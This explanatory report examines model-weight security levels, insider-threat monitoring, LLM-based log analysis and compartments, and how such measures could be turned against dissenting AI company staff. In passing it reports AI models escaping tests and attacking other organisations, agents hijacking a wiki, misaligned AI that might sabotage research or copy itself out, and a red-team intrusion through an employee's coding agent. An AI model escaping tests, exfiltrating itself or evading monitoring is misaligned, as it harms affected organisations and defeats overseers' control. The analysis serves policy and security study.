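# Model-weight security and the monitoring of AI company staff

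## What the security levels for model weights require

Model-weight security is the protection of advanced AI models against theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their strongest models private, and security researchers expect the intelligence services of powerful states to try to steal them. Some employees need access to the weights for their work, so proposals for protecting weights include having companies log what staff do, restrict what they can access and check who they are. The company holds the resulting records and powers, and its leaders may one day face employees who object to the leaders' actions.

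### Why a state would steal weights, and why it might recruit an employee

Training a leading model takes computing power, data and research know-how, and produces the weights. RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, examined the economics of stealing them in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief with the weights avoids the training costs and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure designers set before training, but that is a far smaller secret, and an expert might infer it from the weights. The developer's usage restrictions and monitoring don't apply to the stolen copy.

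By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered. It cites news reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, and attributes neither leak to a state. States would have a stronger motive to take weights if models could do AI research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of controls for AI companies, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue that such models could rapidly improve AI, which gives governments strong reasons to acquire them or to keep rivals from having them.

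The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. An outsider has to break through several layers of security to reach them, but an employee with authorised access is already past most of those layers. RAND lists five ways an attacker can get access through people: bribing or persuading them, extorting them, training agents who apply for jobs at the company, gaining leverage over the company (as an investor, for instance), and buying access with some executives' knowledge.

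Recruiters can lie about who they work for, which makes recruitment easier than it sounds. RAND describes how an adversary fits the story to the target. The recruiter might appeal for openness if an employee thinks the company is too secretive, or present a plan to slow AI down if the employee thinks it is advancing too fast. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade, began because she opposed US policy in Central America.

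This matters for dissenters, employees who object to the company's conduct, either internally or to outsiders. A sincere critic and one deceived by a foreign intelligence service may hold the same opinions and even copy the same document. RAND's list doesn't include tracking employees' opinions, but a security team that took the warning about recruitment seriously would still have a reason to be interested in them.

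### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND's scale begins by sorting attackers' operations into five classes by people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions for a companion framework on research know-how. The first class is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The second is a single professional with several weeks and $10,000, and the third is a team of ten with several months and $1 million. The fourth is the standard operation of a capable intelligence service, with a hundred people, a year, $10 million, and state powers such as the interception of communications. The fifth is an operation in which a thousand people with skills years ahead of anything public spend years and up to $1 billion on one target.

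The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes of attacker one for one, so SL3 should probably stop a ten-person crime group. The standard is weaker for SL5, where RAND asks only for a plausible claim that the system would stop most of the strongest states' highest-priority attacks. RAND puts insiders, meaning people with authorised access, in the third class with crime syndicates, terrorist organisations and industrial spies, and lists "disgruntled employees" there by name. It groups these attackers together because defending against each takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

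To decide what each security level requires, RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. In five of them, the attacker works through people. The other 33 include unpatched software, exposed passwords, compromised suppliers, infected USB sticks, querying a model until the attacker can imitate it, and military seizure of a data centre. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They also had experts score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. They generally introduced a countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route it was meant to counter.

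The scores roughly reflect the middle of the experts' opinions, which varied much more on human intelligence operations than on ordinary hacking. The experts did agree that insiders were a significant source of risk.

The table lists what RAND adds at each level in three areas. Each level also includes everything required at the levels below it. An insider-threat programme is the staff, tools and procedures a company uses to detect and investigate harmful insiders. Two-party authorisation requires two people to approve an action.

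| Level | Logging | Access | Personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Keep an access log or audit trail | Give each person the least access the job needs; require multifactor authentication | Give new employees basic security training |
| SL2 | Record every sensitive interaction in a system that allows no editing; search the network for stray copies of the weights | Admit only relevant employees, which can mean the whole development team; require hardware security keys | Train all staff periodically; put monitoring software on devices before they connect; test staff with fake phishing messages |
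| SL3 | Add automated anomaly detection and manual checks on a sample of interactions | Let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies; require two-party authorisation for changes to sensitive code | Run an insider-threat programme; check every employee's background; screen people with sensitive access every six months; tell staff about the monitoring |
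| SL4 | Protect the logs in hardware; raise an alert at any behaviour outside known patterns; record all physical entry | Cap outgoing data in hardware; let no one or two people reach the machines without further approval | Model checks on people with direct access on those for US nuclear-weapons personnel; test employees' integrity occasionally; vet investors |
| SL5 | No new entry | Keep every copy on an isolated network or in specialised tamper-proof hardware; let nobody work with the system alone | Give senior officials and people with sensitive access physical protection and counterintelligence support |

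For employees, the largest change comes between SL2 and SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 already keeps detailed records of who accessed what. At SL3 it starts treating staff as possible attackers and trains them to report suspicious behavior by colleagues.

To support that training, RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed concerning behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. Because the figure covers only convicted people, it does not show how many harmless colleagues behave in the same ways, which one would need to know to judge how often such reports would identify the wrong person.

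Some of the measures would constrain leaders too. At SL4, RAND wants every employee to know how to report suspected illegitimate access to the weights, including outside the organisation, and it names the FBI as the place to report it if a senior official is involved. At the same level, RAND wants the security team to have a veto over product and workplace decisions that weaken protection, and the company to run monitoring systems that most employees cannot see.

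The experts disagreed about how strict security should be. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. A few thought SL3 was sufficient against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

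### The SL5 Standard

In March 2026, Thiergart and five colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard that converts part of the top level, SL5, into specific controls. All six work in the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The task force aims to give leading AI companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could reach the level within six months of choosing to. (The institute's web page on the project, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months.) Secure buildings and redesigned chips take years, so the first draft covers only the requirements that a company must start on early.

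Security staff from the companies helped shape the text. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, and add that being listed does not imply endorsement. The list, still incomplete in March, consisted mostly of security executives, engineers and company founders, and nobody on it was identified as speaking for employees.

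The threat model uses RAND's strongest attacker, the thousand-person operation with a billion dollars. Its main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, where models do most of the work of building their successors. The list of things to protect is longer than RAND's. Besides the weights of "covered models", those a company designates as needing SL5, it includes research and software that would help a rival catch up, as well as models' input data and outputs. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI system, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a kind of insider, but they leave specific defences against it to later versions.

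The wider scope affects staff because research know-how, unlike weights stored on servers, is spread across code, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that protecting it requires broader restrictions on daily work.

The controls fall into five streams:

- Network security cuts the company's most sensitive network off from the outside world and places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", inner zones with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time.
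- Physical security borrows from the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence: unbroken walls, generally no windows, no wireless devices, and double doors that admit only authorised people.
- Machine security asks chipmakers for AI processors that can shut out the computer they are plugged into and that run only signed code.
- Personnel security sorts staff into five tiers of vetting, monitoring and access.
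- Supply-chain security covers suppliers and components, and extends to incoming data, which the company must quarantine and screen for planted attacks.

The personnel stream affects dissent most directly, but other streams affect it too. Working in a room without phones or cameras, on a network with no outside connection, would make it hard for a spy to take out secrets and, for the same reasons, hard for an employee to take out evidence of wrongdoing.

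### What binds companies, and where they stood in 2026

Neither document has legal force. RAND describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Thiergart and colleagues phrase their requirements as obligations because they build on a US government catalogue of security controls, but their text is a preliminary draft and binds only a company that adopts it. That company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify its secure facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

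Some of the rules borrowed for the security levels are binding on other organisations. A US executive order requires bodies that handle classified information to run insider-threat programmes. An AI company with no classified work can choose to run one, but the order does not require it to.

AI legislation is less specific. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. Neither law prescribes RAND's levels. Other laws may restrict security measures. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much staff monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois would permit.

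A separate RAND study draws on the nuclear, chemical, and health-care industries to identify four foundations of a working compliance regime: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The SL5 Standard so far provides a partial draft of the security requirements.

At least 12 companies had published their own frameworks describing the tests and safeguards they intended to adopt as their models improved, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Eleven of the policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cover weight security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary that predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, found that only Anthropic aimed to protect weights against states and doubted that it was on track to do so in time. By mid-2026 five leading developers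 had issued fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that these had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, estimates that leading companies were at roughly SL3, which is enough protection against criminals and insiders but not against states. This is an outside judgement of overall security, and any given company may not have adopted every SL3 measure. The commentary also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is different from copying its weights, so the incident is better evidence about contractors' access than about the security of the weights. The Institute for Security and Technology also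 judges that current best practice falls short of SL5, and thinks AI research will probably be automated before companies reach that level.

### Insider power grabs and the question of repurposing

In an insider power grab, a few people at an AI company, either its leaders or people close to them, try to use its systems to seize illegitimate power, for instance over a government. Security planners mostly picture a thief who acts against the leaders. Executives are well placed for a power grab because they can direct training, decide who may use the strongest model and assign work without explaining it. Their plan might need staff to keep quiet. Engineers could notice a training run that belongs to no known project, or a model that favours one person's interests, and they could refuse to help, alert the board, or go to a regulator or a newspaper while there was still time to stop it. As AI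 systems took over the work, fewer people would be close enough to notice anything, so the plan would depend less on their silence. Thiergart and colleagues are preparing for that same stage of automation.

Leaders with no such plan may also want critics to stay silent, for ordinary reasons such as embarrassment or a pending deal. Repurposing means using anti-theft monitoring to find, deter or punish dissenters, whatever the motive. A log, an access rule or a background check may reveal a lot about spies but little about dissenters, the reverse, or a lot about both. Whether weight security gives leaders an effective way to act against dissent depends on what each measure reveals, who inside the company can use the results, and what leaders could already do without them.

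## Activity logs and alerts

Most measures against theft depend on records of what people do on company systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices recommends that AI companies log users' actions, monitor their behaviour and detect anomalies as part of a programme against insider threats. The forum is an industry body, and its advice draws on member companies' publications and on discussions with their security experts. How much a company can learn about a dissenter from these records depends on which activities it logs and how it searches the logs.

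### From an event to an alert

Suppose a researcher opens another team's report on a failed safety test at 11 p.m. and emails a copy to an outside address. Several systems record this. The login service logs the account, the device, the network address and how the researcher proved their identity. The document store logs which file was opened and when, and the mail server logs the recipient and the attachment. If the researcher is in the office, the badge reader at the door also has a record of their entry. Companies can also log typed commands, web addresses visited, network transfers, files copied to USB sticks, chat messages and phone calls.

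Prompts to AI tools are a newer kind of record. In a criminal case over a recording device hidden at OpenAI, prosecutors allege that an engineer used a workplace productivity tool and a spouse's chatbot account to research how to build and conceal such devices. Cross (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* that these queries contributed to the case. An employee who asks the company's chatbot how the law protects whistleblowers creates a similar record.

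The company copies its records to a central store. At SL2, logs of sensitive interactions already can't be edited. At SL4, RAND suggests sending them through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, to a separate isolated network. Neither a thief nor an executive can then erase the evidence. These protections don't limit who can read the logs.

Software then compares new records with normal behaviour. For traffic to and from the weights, the SL4 alerts rely on a short list of well-understood uses, and staff either add any new activity to the list or treat it as a breach. This works for a server with a few fixed jobs, but RAND doubts that a company could do it for all its systems. Nobody could list in this way everything a researcher does in a working day.

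Detection software often compares a person's activity with their own past behavior. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a system that splits an employee's activity into overlapping windows of ten events. For each new window, it finds the three most similar ones in that person's recent history. A language model compares the new window with those three and scores 17 risk indicators from 0 to 1, including work outside the person's usual hours, the number of files opened, contact with unfamiliar outside domains, and actions that don't fit the person's job. A second model receives the scores in order and labels each window benign or malicious. It is instructed to treat an overall score above 0.5 in three or more consecutive windows as a confirmed insider threat.

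The researcher with the safety report would probably score highly on several of these indicators. The scores measure changes in behavior rather than harm, and people who have just discovered something alarming at work tend to change their habits.

A threshold determines when unusual activity triggers an alert. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tests language models on the records of a simulated company. Its pipeline passes an employee to an investigator when two different warning signs appear within seven days. A separate scanner raises an alert for single events that are serious on their own, such as a password in published code. A honeypot, or decoy, requires no model of normal behaviour. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has been given access to, so opening it triggers an alert. RAND adds that many experts consider honeypots ineffective.

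Alerts usually go to the security team first, but other departments may get involved. In the insider-threat programme that Thiergart and colleagues propose, the security, legal and human resources teams work together, and the company can suspend a person's access when there are signs of risk. In Flynt's pipeline, a language model investigates alerts. It receives the employee's full activity record and chat history, so one late-night email could lead to a review of all their messages. The model then returns a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat, with evidence and a recommended action.

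### Records about the weights and records about people

RAND lists weight monitoring separately from the insider-threat programme, and the two produce different records. Weight monitoring records who connected to the servers, what code they ran, how long they stayed connected and how much data left. At SL3, RAND calls for software that detects sharp rises in traffic, long connections, large outputs that no human could read, and jumps in the number of connections. These records contain employees' names but reveal almost nothing about their opinions.

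Activity logs can be good evidence of theft, because stealing a leading model means moving an unusual amount of data. A thief could shrink the copy by storing each weight less precisely, or could take only part of the model. RAND therefore advises security teams to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the model's size in memory. For a one-terabyte model, that could still be around 100 gigabytes, while a safety report takes up a few megabytes. A company can also add up each person's transfers over several months, which makes it harder to take the weights in small pieces.

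Records about people include messages, browsing, working hours, movements around the office and personnel files. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which considers human resources records especially important for insider-threat programmes. NIST cites evidence that "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes, and suggests using such signs to target monitoring. It warns that using these records could raise serious privacy concerns, and wants lawyers involved.

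An employee who has objected to a product launch and quarrelled with a manager over it fits NIST's description. Closer monitoring may then reveal that the employee broke a minor rule, which gives the company grounds for discipline. The company could end up using security monitoring against critics in this way even if nobody had set out to find them.

The SL5 Standard ties the intensity of monitoring to a person's access. For the two lowest of its five tiers, monitoring consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while for the highest tier the company intensively monitors how people use the most restricted systems. The standard leaves the monitoring techniques and alert thresholds to a separate document, and those details will largely determine how much the company learns about a person beyond their use of the systems.

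Keeping the two sets of records apart is harder when a company also wants to protect algorithmic insights. To detect the theft of a training method, the company has to monitor at least some of the documents and messages that staff use to discuss their work, and staff also use these to discuss their worries about the company.

### What three people would leave in the logs

The table compares a spy, a whistleblower and a researcher who works with an outside evaluator (an organisation that tests the company's models). The entries are inferences from the indicators above, not measurements of real cases.

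| Record | Spy | Whistleblower | Researcher working with an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transfer of weights | Likely, if the weights are the target | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless the agreed tests require it |
| Files outside the person's own job | Likely | Likely, when gathering evidence | Sometimes |
| Outside contact | Probably hidden, and off company systems | A lawyer, regulator or journalist, perhaps hidden | Open and frequent |
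| Material sent out | Code, training methods or weights | Evidence about the concern | Test results and details of the model |
| Unusual hours | Possible | Possible | Possible, near a deadline |
| Tone of messages | Probably ordinary | Often critical, but not always | Varies |
| Approval on file | None for the theft | Usually none | Usually present |

A large, unexplained transfer of weights best distinguishes the spy. The content of the documents also helps, since a foreign laboratory has more use for training code than for complaints about a rushed safety test. The recipient's identity can help too, if the company can establish it. Unusual hours, outside contact and reading beyond one's job don't distinguish between the three people, though all three behaviors appear in some form on Alghamdi and colleagues' list of indicators.

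Secretive behavior also does little to distinguish spies from whistleblowers. A whistleblower who fears dismissal may use a personal phone and an encrypted messaging app, as a spy would. An employee deceived by a foreign recruiter would leave the same traces as a whistleblower, and the company might never be able to tell them apart from its logs.

When a researcher emails an evaluator, the main record that distinguishes routine contact from a leak is permission, such as a signed agreement. Managers decide who gets permission, so this record shows whether the company approved of the contact, not whether the contact did any harm. People can lose their jobs over this distinction. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety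 organisation.

Flynt's simulation shows how a detection test can treat discontent as a threat. It includes a careless developer, a thief and a "disgruntled" employee. The thief copies files in bulk, emails data to a personal account and tricks a colleague. The disgruntled employee writes passive-aggressive messages, reads other departments' project tickets and logs in at odd hours, but the logs contain no record of her taking anything out of the company. The benchmark still counts a model as correct if it calls her suspicious or a likely threat, as all ten models Flynt tested did.

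Flynt also wrote the thief's messages in a neutral tone, on the assumption that a malicious insider would hide any anger. All ten models still caught the thief, and eight listed a change of tone among the evidence. But because Flynt decided in advance how each character would behave, the results show what models do with such records and can't show how real spies or unhappy employees write.

### An illustrative example with 5,000 staff

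Even a fairly accurate detector can find more dissenters than spies, because there are more dissenters to find. In an invented example, a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 2 are spies and 25 contact outsiders in good faith, as whistleblowers or as researchers seeking advice. The detector uses all the company's records. It flags 90 per cent of the spies and, because their traces look similar, 90 per cent of the staff acting in good faith. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 4,973 people.

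On average it flags about 74 people: 1.8 spies, 22.5 good-faith contacts and 49.7 others. Only about 2 per cent of those flagged are spies and 30 per cent are good-faith contacts, so an investigator who picked a name at random would be 12 or 13 times as likely to pick a good-faith contact as a spy.

| Detector | Spies flagged | Good-faith contacts flagged | Others flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
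| All records, 1% false alarms among others | 1.8 | 22.5 | 49.7 | 74.0 |
| All records, 0.1% false alarms among others | 1.8 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 29.3 |
| Weight transfers only, all staff, 1% false alarms | 1.8 | 0.25 | 49.7 | 51.8 |
| Weight transfers only, 170 people with access, 1% false alarms | 1.8 | under 0.01 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

In the second row, the company has improved the detector so that it makes a tenth as many errors about everyone else. The list shrinks to about 29 people, but more than three-quarters of them are now good-faith contacts and still only 6 per cent are spies. This version is much more useful than the first to a leader who wants to find dissenters.

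Basing the detector only on weight transfers removes most of the good-faith contacts from the list, because they have no more reason than anyone else to move the weights. If the detector still flags 1 per cent of all non-spies, the expected number of good-faith contacts on the list falls from 22.5 to 0.25. There are still about 50 false alarms, but they no longer mainly involve people who have spoken to outsiders.

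A company would need to apply this detector only to people who can reach the weights. RAND's SL3 limits allow up to 170 people in its three groups, if nobody belongs to more than one. If both spies are among those 170, the detector flags between three and four people on average, about half of them spies, which is few enough to investigate carefully.

The improvement depends on what the spies want, because this detector completely misses a spy who steals training methods or has no access to the weights. A company worried about theft of both weights and methods will want other evidence too, and each additional source of personal records brings back some of the problem in the first row.

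The assumption that good-faith contacts look exactly like spies is deliberately harsh. If the detector flagged only 30 per cent of them, the first list would still include 7.5 good-faith contacts, about four times the number of spies. Running the detector every month would also flag about 565 of the 4,973 other employees at least once in a year, if its false alarms fell on people at random. If alerts were kept permanently, more than a tenth of the staff would then have a mark against them for no reason.

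### Language models as readers

Companies have long stored more messages than anyone could read. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5,000 employees each write 2,000 words a day. Reading all ten million words at 250 words a minute would take more than 80 people eight hours. A language model would process about 13 million tokens, which would cost less than $70 a day at RAND's 2024 upper estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens. Even if the model read every message ten times alongside different records, it would cost less than $700 a day.

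OpenAI reportedly uses a model in this way to look for the sources of leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report from The Information, a technology news site. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model identifies files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. Palazzolo's original report, *Source*, describes this as cross-referencing news articles with access logs.

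The account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. A company would need little new surveillance to run such a tool, since it already keeps messages and access logs for ordinary work. The Decoder suggests, without confirmation, that the tool may build on an internal agent that OpenAI's engineers designed to help employees analyse company data.

A news article about internal affairs contains no weights, so the reported tool does nothing directly to stop their theft. It also works the same way whether the article reveals a product plan or evidence of wrongdoing. Either way, the result is a list of people who could have been the source. (OpenAI also asked its models to identify the hidden recorder, as Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*, reports.)

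Activity logs are harder to read in full than messages because computers produce so many entries. Alghamdi and colleagues used a synthetic dataset with almost 80 million log entries from 2,000 imaginary employees over 18 months. Running their models on every window of activity was impractical, even for the 99 malicious employees, who accounted for 3.4 million windows. They ran the models on 9,571 of these, using the dataset's labels to choose stretches of malicious activity and the normal activity around them. A real company would not have these labels, so it would need software that uses less computing power to select records for the language model, and that software would also make errors.

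Test results vary widely between models. In Flynt's simulation, most of the ten models flagged one of 48 innocent employees during a period when nobody was doing anything wrong. At that rate, a company with 5,000 staff would flag about 100 innocent people, twice as many as in the example above. The worst model flagged 39 of the 48, although its final verdicts scored as well as those of seven other models.

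The models also tended to flag the victim of an attack as a suspect. The thief in the simulation phones a colleague and then logs in to the colleague's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight classified the colleague as suspicious or a likely threat. Some of them even noted that he was using his normal device elsewhere that day. Logs link an action to an account, but identifying the person behind it takes judgement that most of these models lacked.

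Threats are also probably far more common in these tests than in a real company. Malicious activity made up 46 per cent of the windows that Alghamdi and colleagues' models classified. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their precision, the share of flagged windows that were malicious, doesn't reflect how rare threats are in the full dataset. Malicious activity made up almost 4 per cent of Flynt's records, and *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) set it at 1 per cent of log entries to make the test more realistic. All three studies used synthetic data, so the false-alarm rate at a real AI company remains unknown.

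A language model is also easy to redirect. Flynt's system and the one from Alghamdi and colleagues both rely on written instructions that describe what counts as suspicious. An analyst with access to such a system could rewrite the instructions to search the same messages for criticism of the chief executive instead of signs of theft, without buying new software or collecting more data. Older detection software usually needed new rules or training data for each new target, which took time and involved more people who might object.

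### Records of AI agents' work

Companies have good reason to log what AI agents do as well as what people do. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), like the SL5 Standard, treats AI models as potential insiders. The paper advises the US government to continuously monitor the models it uses for sensitive work, and counts unauthorised whistleblowing by a model among the risks. The same reasoning applies inside an AI company, where agents may write code, run experiments and handle confidential research.

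An agent's log normally includes the instructions it received, so monitoring the agent also means monitoring the person who gave them. These instructions can reveal more than older kinds of logs do. If an engineer looks through files to find out who approved an unexplained training run, the log lists only the files opened, and there could be many reasons for opening them. If the engineer asks an agent to do it, the log contains the suspicion in plain words, perhaps days before the engineer has decided whether to report it.

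A company can use agent logs to catch a spy who asks an agent for help moving the weights. If it logs executives' sessions too, it can also catch an executive who tells agents to train a model to serve the executive's private interests. If the company stopped keeping these logs, it would lose a way to catch both of them, along with any agent that misbehaved on its own. A design that collects less might store the agent's actions separately from the identity of the person who instructed it.

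## Access controls and compartments

Access controls determine which files an employee can open, while logs record the files they did open. Most access controls follow the need-to-know rule, under which people see only the information their work requires. A compartment applies this rule to one body of information, such as the training plans for a new model, and only people named on the compartment's list can see it.

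A foreign intelligence service that recruits an employee gets only what that employee can reach, so narrow access makes each recruit less useful. Narrow access also limits what employees can learn about wrongdoing. But the same controls can stop executives from using a model in secret, as long as they can't change the rules for themselves.

### How the controls stop a thief

Staff tend to collect permissions as they move between projects. RAND recommends that security teams at SL2 remove permissions people no longer need, and that at SL3 access to the weights expire unless the company renews it. This limits hackers as well as spies, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's permissions.

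People can work with the weights without being able to copy them. RAND describes several ways to arrange this at SL3. For example, staff might be limited to functions that the security team has checked, such as one that sends text to the model and returns its reply. The checks have to be thorough, because even a function that returns one weight at a time would let a thief copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

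Researchers who need more freedom might run any code on a server that limits its output, perhaps to 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, which could be enough for a useful copy of a one-terabyte model. Fifty researchers working together would need two months, so the number of people with access matters as well as the quota.

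The most flexible option is an isolated network, where staff can do what they like with the weights but can't carry storage devices in or out. At SL5, several people have to review and approve anything that leaves the network, and the total can't exceed 50 gigabytes a month.

Thiergart and colleagues are stricter about the Weight Enclaves. Nobody can write and run code there interactively, and the machines run only code that the company has tested and signed. In the secure rooms where staff use the wider network, two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone below the top vetting tier needs an escort from that tier, and the company logs everything the visitor does.

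Two-party authorisation stops a lone insider who has passed all these barriers, because a second person must approve any request to copy a model or change the code that protects it. A company can enforce this with approval software, or by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the rule by forcing a change through or editing the files directly.

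At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights also have to wait at least 24 hours. Without the delay, a thief who had taken over several employees' devices could propose and approve a change overnight. The NIST guidance in the SL5 Standard suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

### OpenAI's shared code repository

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had long given its staff much wider access than this. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reproduces the story, which relies mainly on five people familiar with the company's practices. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also used to keep much of its research documentation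 on GitHub and Slack.

Some staff began to complain before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees argued to senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily get sensitive information about the company's technology. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

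OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and the monorepo doesn't contain all its code or any model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The employees' and OpenAI's accounts are mostly compatible, since the employees were mainly worried about algorithmic insights and OpenAI's firmest claim was about the weights.

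Wide access has become riskier because AI can search material that people once had to read themselves. The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers, but an AI agent can now search it. According to a court filing, the engineer facing charges over the hidden recorder used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

Outsiders have reached the monorepo too. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at the security start-up Hacktron reached it in less than 72 hours, starting from a bug in OpenAI's community forum. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they combined two vulnerabilities to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts, then entered the repository through an employee's coding agent. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. Separate repositories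 would have isolated the projects from each other better.

OpenAI began to tighten its security in 2026. Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, had taken charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems. One of them said Sottiaux had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure in August. On November 2, OpenAI announced another round of testing, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses.

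The employees who complained about wide access were dissenters who wanted tighter security. If OpenAI takes their advice, though, later dissenters may see less of what the company is doing.

### Fewer people who could notice misconduct

Employees can object only to things they know about. Months before OpenAI's models escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, two employees who knew about the tests emailed executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring and securing its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told them the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time.

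When many employees know about an incident, that can also help the public find out about it. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, with comments from unnamed employees who had known for weeks. If OpenAI had limited knowledge of the incident to a small compartment, reporters would have had fewer people to ask.

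A company can keep information private for a long time even when all its staff know it. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 that a hacker had got into its internal messaging systems. According to Fortune (2024), the company had not publicly reported the breach when the New York Times revealed it more than a year later.

Compartments can also split up evidence of wrongdoing. If an executive ordered staff to train a model that secretly favoured the executive's interests, one team might see unusual training data and another might see unusual test results. Each team could think of an innocent explanation, and neither would be allowed to discuss what it saw with the other. The same separation would make it harder for a spy in one team to work out how the company trains its models.

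The number of people who see evidence of misconduct matters a lot if few of them would report it. Suppose that one in a hundred would and that each decides independently. With 300 people, the chance of at least one report is about 95 per cent. It falls to 26 per cent with 30 people and 3 per cent with three. But small groups may behave differently, because their members may feel more responsible for speaking up or leaders may have picked them for their loyalty.

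Most of this harm comes from restricting documents and discussion. Few dissenters need the weights themselves, so a company could cut the number of people who can copy them without hiding much from everyone else. Researchers who study a model's internal workings are an exception. RAND notes that popular software for this research gives users full access to the weights, which breaks RAND's SL3 rules. If a company shut these researchers out without building them safer tools, fewer people could discover that someone had trained a hidden loyalty into a model.

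### A shorter list of suspects

Compartments also make it easier to work out who leaked something. For example, if a company has 3,000 staff and each document is open to a separately chosen random tenth of them, 300 people could have leaked any one document. If the same person leaks a second document, only about 30 people will have had access to both, and a third leak narrows the group to about three.

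These figures are averages for any one, two or three documents. Because the leaker had access to every leaked document, the list after three leaks would be closer to four people, the leaker and three innocent colleagues, which is few enough for a company to question them all.

| Who can open each document | After one leak | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
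| An independent half of staff | 1,500 | 750 | 375 |
| An independent tenth of staff | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| The same tenth every time | 300 | 300 | 300 |

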